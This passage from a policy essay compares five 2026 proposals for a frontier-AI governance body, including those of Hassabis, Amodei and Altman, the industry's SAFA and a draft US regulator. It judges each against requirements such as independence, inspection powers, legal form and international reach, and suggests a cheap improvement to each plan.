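The exact fractions are debatable, but the director and the developers should have no vote on any of these decisions. No minister should be able to close the body alone, because a minister it has embarrassed would have a motive to do so. A body that discovers few problems may still be doing good, since developers may be behaving well only because they expect an inspection. Before closing the body, the legislature could suspend its routine inspections at a few randomly chosen sites for a year and then send inspectors in without warning. If standards had slipped there, the body was doing good even though it had discovered few problems.

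## Test the proposals of 2026 against the requirements

In 2026, five plans for creating an AGI governance body competed for support. Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded Standards Body. The Trump administration drafted a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA. After that plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without the government. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block dangerous models, and Sam Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States.

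The table marks each plan on eight requirements. A plan meets a requirement if it contains the main protections the body needs for it, and partly meets it if it contains only some of them. "Unmet" means a known feature of the plan works against the requirement, and "unstated" means the plan's backers have not settled or disclosed the matter. The draft US plan and SAFA have no published text, so their marks are based on press reports. The marks for Altman's forum are based on the summary in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and "unstated" there means only that Axios does not mention the matter.

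| | Hassabis's Standards Body | Draft US plan | SAFA | Amodei's agency | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet | Met | Unstated |
| Mandate | Unmet | Unstated | Unstated | Partly met | Unstated |
| Management | Partly met | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Independence | Partly met | Unstated | Unmet | Partly met | Unstated |
| Inspection and penalties | Partly met | Unstated | Unstated | Partly met | Partly met |
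| Rule changes | Partly met | Unstated | Unstated | Partly met | Unstated |
| International reach | Partly met | Unstated | Unstated | Partly met | Partly met |
| Limits and review | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Partly met | Unstated |

More than half the marks are "unstated". Essays and leaked drafts are much shorter than statutes, so these gaps are not yet faults. But the companies with the most at stake will lobby whoever fills them.

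### Hassabis's Standards Body

Hassabis published his plan on July 14. The United States would set up the body as a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. The body would work with government agencies and the National Laboratories on tests that affect national security. It would also encourage frontier developers to vet key staff, protect their networks, publish technical details of their models and put enough resources into safety research. He told Axios he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

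Under the plan, developers would share their models voluntarily until the testing protocol proved "effective and robust", after which formal rules "could quickly follow". Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start. But Bengio wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

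Hassabis's essay partly provides for the audits, since he wants the body to encourage a network of outside auditors. But he gives no roadmap and doesn't say who would decide whether the protocol was robust, or by when. A developer whose models kept failing would have a strong reason to argue that the protocol wasn't robust. Bengio's objection therefore stands, and the plan only partly meets the requirement on legal form.

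The review period also has no minimum length. Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days before release", though Kahn describes it as at least 30 days. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could comply by handing over a model on Friday and releasing it on Monday.

Hassabis wants the body to support innovation and encourage responsible behavior, but he does not say which should take priority when they conflict. That would leave the body free to choose between them, as the Atomic Energy Commission was when it approved the Detroit reactor, so his proposal does not meet the requirement for the mandate.

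He is more specific about who would run the body. In the essay he promised only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but in the Axios interview he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. He has not said who would choose these people or how long they would serve. He also does not propose a compulsory levy to fund the body, so a developer could threaten to withhold its share, at least while the system was voluntary.

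Inspections would come too late, because the body would review models only when a developer was about to release them. It would never review Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company uses heavily but does not plan to release. Under mandatory rules, a model that failed the tests could not enter the US market. That is a strong penalty, but Hassabis lists no smaller ones for offenses such as hiding an accident.

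The plan is strongest on how the tests would change. The body would update them perhaps every quarter, retire those that had become too easy and eventually write private tests that developers could not train toward. At first, though, it would consult the developers when designing tests, and Hassabis offers no safeguard against an update that quietly makes a test easier.

The rules would apply to frontier models from any country. Kahn suggests that foreign regulators might come to rely on the body's verdicts, as many already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's. But a government that built a model for its own armed forces would not need access to the American market, and people abroad could still download an open-weight model that had failed. Hassabis hopes for an international consensus but does not explain how to reach one. He also does not discuss appeals or any outside review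 of whether the body works.

### The draft US plan and why it stalled

The Trump administration had a practical reason to want a regulator. In June it improvised export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, and lifting them took two and a half weeks of negotiation. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies called the interventions excessive.

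Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an alternative plan, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. It would create an independent regulator, similar to FINRA, that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its backers hoped to satisfy both Wall Street, which feared cyberattacks, and AI companies, which wanted predictable rules. The two industries would have a larger role in setting the standards together. By July 20 the plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it.

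Bringing in the banks has some merit, because a bank loses money if a model helps hackers and would therefore have reason to oppose a lax test that a developer liked. It would have much less reason to use its influence on pathogen tests. The story doesn't specify which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do, so seven of the plan's eight marks are "unstated".

Kahn says the SEC was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but that seems to be wrong. As Thomas notes, Congress has also created such organisations for the electricity grid and horse racing, and the SEC supervises neither. The SEC has long experience of supervising FINRA but none of testing AI models. Its power to make brokers join FINRA comes from securities law, which the president could not extend to AI developers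 by executive order. The plan therefore only partly meets the requirement on legal form.

By September the effort had stalled. Li, citing a report by The Information, writes that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan, summarising the same report, says the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, since officials who disliked the plan could cite the two executives' opposition. According to Li, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

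On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed, which suggests that Zuckerberg objects more to a regulator than to audits. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord might be quite different from Bessent's plan, because audits and board oversight can operate without a central body.

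### SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, the body does not appear to have published a charter, confirmed a chief executive or begun work.

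According to Li, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and decide what developers must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. That last task could be valuable, because a promise such as "protect model weights" means little until someone specifies who may copy them and who checks the logs. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough testing and wanted to add to the tests it already runs.

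SAFA fails on legal form because no law would make a developer join and no public agency would supervise it. Stan reports that its enforcement powers are still undefined. SAFA fails on independence because three of the companies it would judge are choosing its leaders and tasks. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Companies that had no part in writing the rules, such as Cohere, would then have to follow them.

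The companies have considered some well-qualified people. Li's list for the senior posts includes Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano. The companies had not approached everyone on the list. They had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese account of the plan. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June, so he would be moving from government to industry within months.

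Christiano's case shows how much roles overlap in this small field. Li describes him as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. If he joined SAFA, he would have ties to a developer, the government's testers and the industry's body. He may be excellent at judging evaluations, but SAFA would need a rule on when he must step aside. The reports mention no such rule and no terms of office, so management is "unstated".

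SAFA would also set the qualifications for outside auditors. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, and its officials may be tempted to use a ready-made list of approved auditors. Developers would then indirectly decide who is fit to audit them. ARI, an American advocacy group, gives a better rule in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*: the government must approve any private assurers and keep the authority to act when they fail.

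Stan notes that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. The three companies can fairly reply that they wanted federal oversight first and turned to SAFA only when the government's plan stalled. But the White House has made further action of its own conditional on an industry agreement, so officials will have a reason to keep waiting if SAFA's members take years to agree or agree on very little.

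### Amodei's federal agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should require tests and audits, and block or reverse any release that does not meet high safety standards. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A federal agency with compulsory powers meets the requirement on legal form, the only "met" in the table.

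The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is far more detailed than the other plans. It would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich company that had not yet sold anything. Such a company could escape the main penalties in the state laws.

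The framework concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The scope is clear, but the framework only partly meets the mandate requirement. The agency "may" act on a violation but is never required to, and Anthropic proposes no rule for weighing safety against delay. Anthropic also leaves open which agency would do the work, who would lead it and how it would pay its experts.

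The framework improves on the state laws in several ways. Independent evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models. Fines would rise with global revenue. Anthropic suggests no rate, but a fine of even 1 percent would be $500 million for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or 500 times the states' maximum for a first violation. The theft of a model's weights would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. But loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might go unreported. Developers would also have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

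Anthropic is more cautious about blocking models than the essay suggests. It lists this power among "possible approaches" and says policymakers could begin with something lighter. One of the safeguards it offers would prevent the agency from blocking a model based on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to show that reports were missing, that an evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or that the developer or its evaluator had found a significant danger in a model "as deployed".

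Suppose government testers got pathogen instructions from a model in 6 of 200 attempts, but the independent evaluator had tested carefully and found nothing. The agency might have to leave the model on the market. Anthropic intends the restriction to prevent the agency from using its power arbitrarily, and it is reasonable to fear that after the events of 2026. But the restriction would make the agency depend on other people's tests, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

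The developers would hire these evaluators themselves. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, paid from a common industry fund. That would be close to ideal, but the framework presents it as an option for governments, so it partly meets the independence requirement.

The agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers. AI time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reviews at the pace METR most recently estimated. Anthropic offers legislators several good options for limiting the agency's power, including requiring it to go to court for every penalty, providing fast appeals, and making emergency orders lapse unless a court upholds them. Anthropic does not suggest any way to measure whether the agency makes people safer.

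Internationally, Amodei favors a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and deny chips to adversaries. It would slowly admit other countries that met its standards. This gives countries a reason to join, but China would start outside the coalition, so the coalition's rules would not bind Chinese developers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines further legislation. Besides risk assessments and outside testing, it would put evaluators inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The new measures would reach internal models much sooner than a check at release would. An evaluator inside Boeing with employee-like access might have heard about the ten-second simulator test.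 Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called it "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). In July, Sacks had seen merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation. That preference is hard to understand if capture means that companies control their regulator, because the companies would fund Hassabis's body and have seats on its board.

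The charge makes more sense if Sacks means that strict rules protect the leading companies from their rivals. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, so his doubt was mainly about who should hold the power.

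The November plan partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because Congress would write the rules and the government would enforce them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though outsiders cannot easily check that. The framework's thresholds are better evidence against Sacks's claim, since they would exempt most small companies but bind Anthropic.

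The waiting period could still favor the leader, depending on how legislators write it. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days at each step, Anthropic would keep its lead. If rivals could work without waiting until they matched the strongest existing model, the rule would shrink that lead. Legislators who take Sacks's charge seriously should choose the second version, although it would do less to slow rivals.

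The plan's prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill but could face resistance from the White House. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of each house to override him, and therefore many Republican votes.

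### Altman's US-led forum

Altman's proposal in the Financial Times, according to Axios, is for a forum led by the United States that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance. In a speech to the UN Security Council on September 23, he said his company would slow down and argued that frontier AI needs both national and international standards, according to Stan. OpenAI also wants Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

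The plan resembles jurisdictional certification, with access to American models as the main incentive. But the threat to withhold those models works only if other countries have no good substitute. About two days after Hassabis published his plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Kahn says almost equaled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that lost access to American models could use a Chinese one instead.

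American leadership might get the forum started quickly, but it is unclear who would certify the United States. If nobody could, other governments would see the forum as a way to protect American companies. The forum therefore only partly meets the requirement on international reach, even though that is its whole purpose.

Its standards would also depend on what American law required. In June OpenAI published a plan for domestic regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for specifying preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. If Congress enacted preemption first, it could cancel Illinois's compulsory audit before any federal audit existed. Anthropic and ARI would both allow preemption only under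 a strong federal law, and only for the functions that law takes over.

### The cheapest improvement to each plan

Hassabis's plan most needs a date when the Standards Body's review becomes compulsory. The law that sets up the body could make review compulsory after 12 months unless Congress votes for more time. A developer that wanted to delay would then have to win a public vote in Congress, rather than keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

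The draft US plan needs a supervisor that understands the tests. The SEC could keep the legal role, but CAISI should repeat a sample of the regulator's evaluations and report the results before the SEC approves a major decision. Even the fully equipped CAISI that IFP describes would cost about a fifteenth of FINRA's budget.

SAFA's founders could add a clause to its charter requiring it to publish every test result, every serious incident and every refusal of access, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Nobody can compel its members to do anything, so public scrutiny may be the only check on them.

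Amodei's agency should be able to act on the government's own tests. Anthropic expects government testers to eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. Congress could count the government testers' findings as an independent evaluation from the start, and developers could still challenge those findings in court.

The most useful change to Altman's forum would be a sentence in its founding agreement requiring auditors from other member countries to certify the United States on the same terms as everyone else. An American president might find this the hardest of the five changes to accept.
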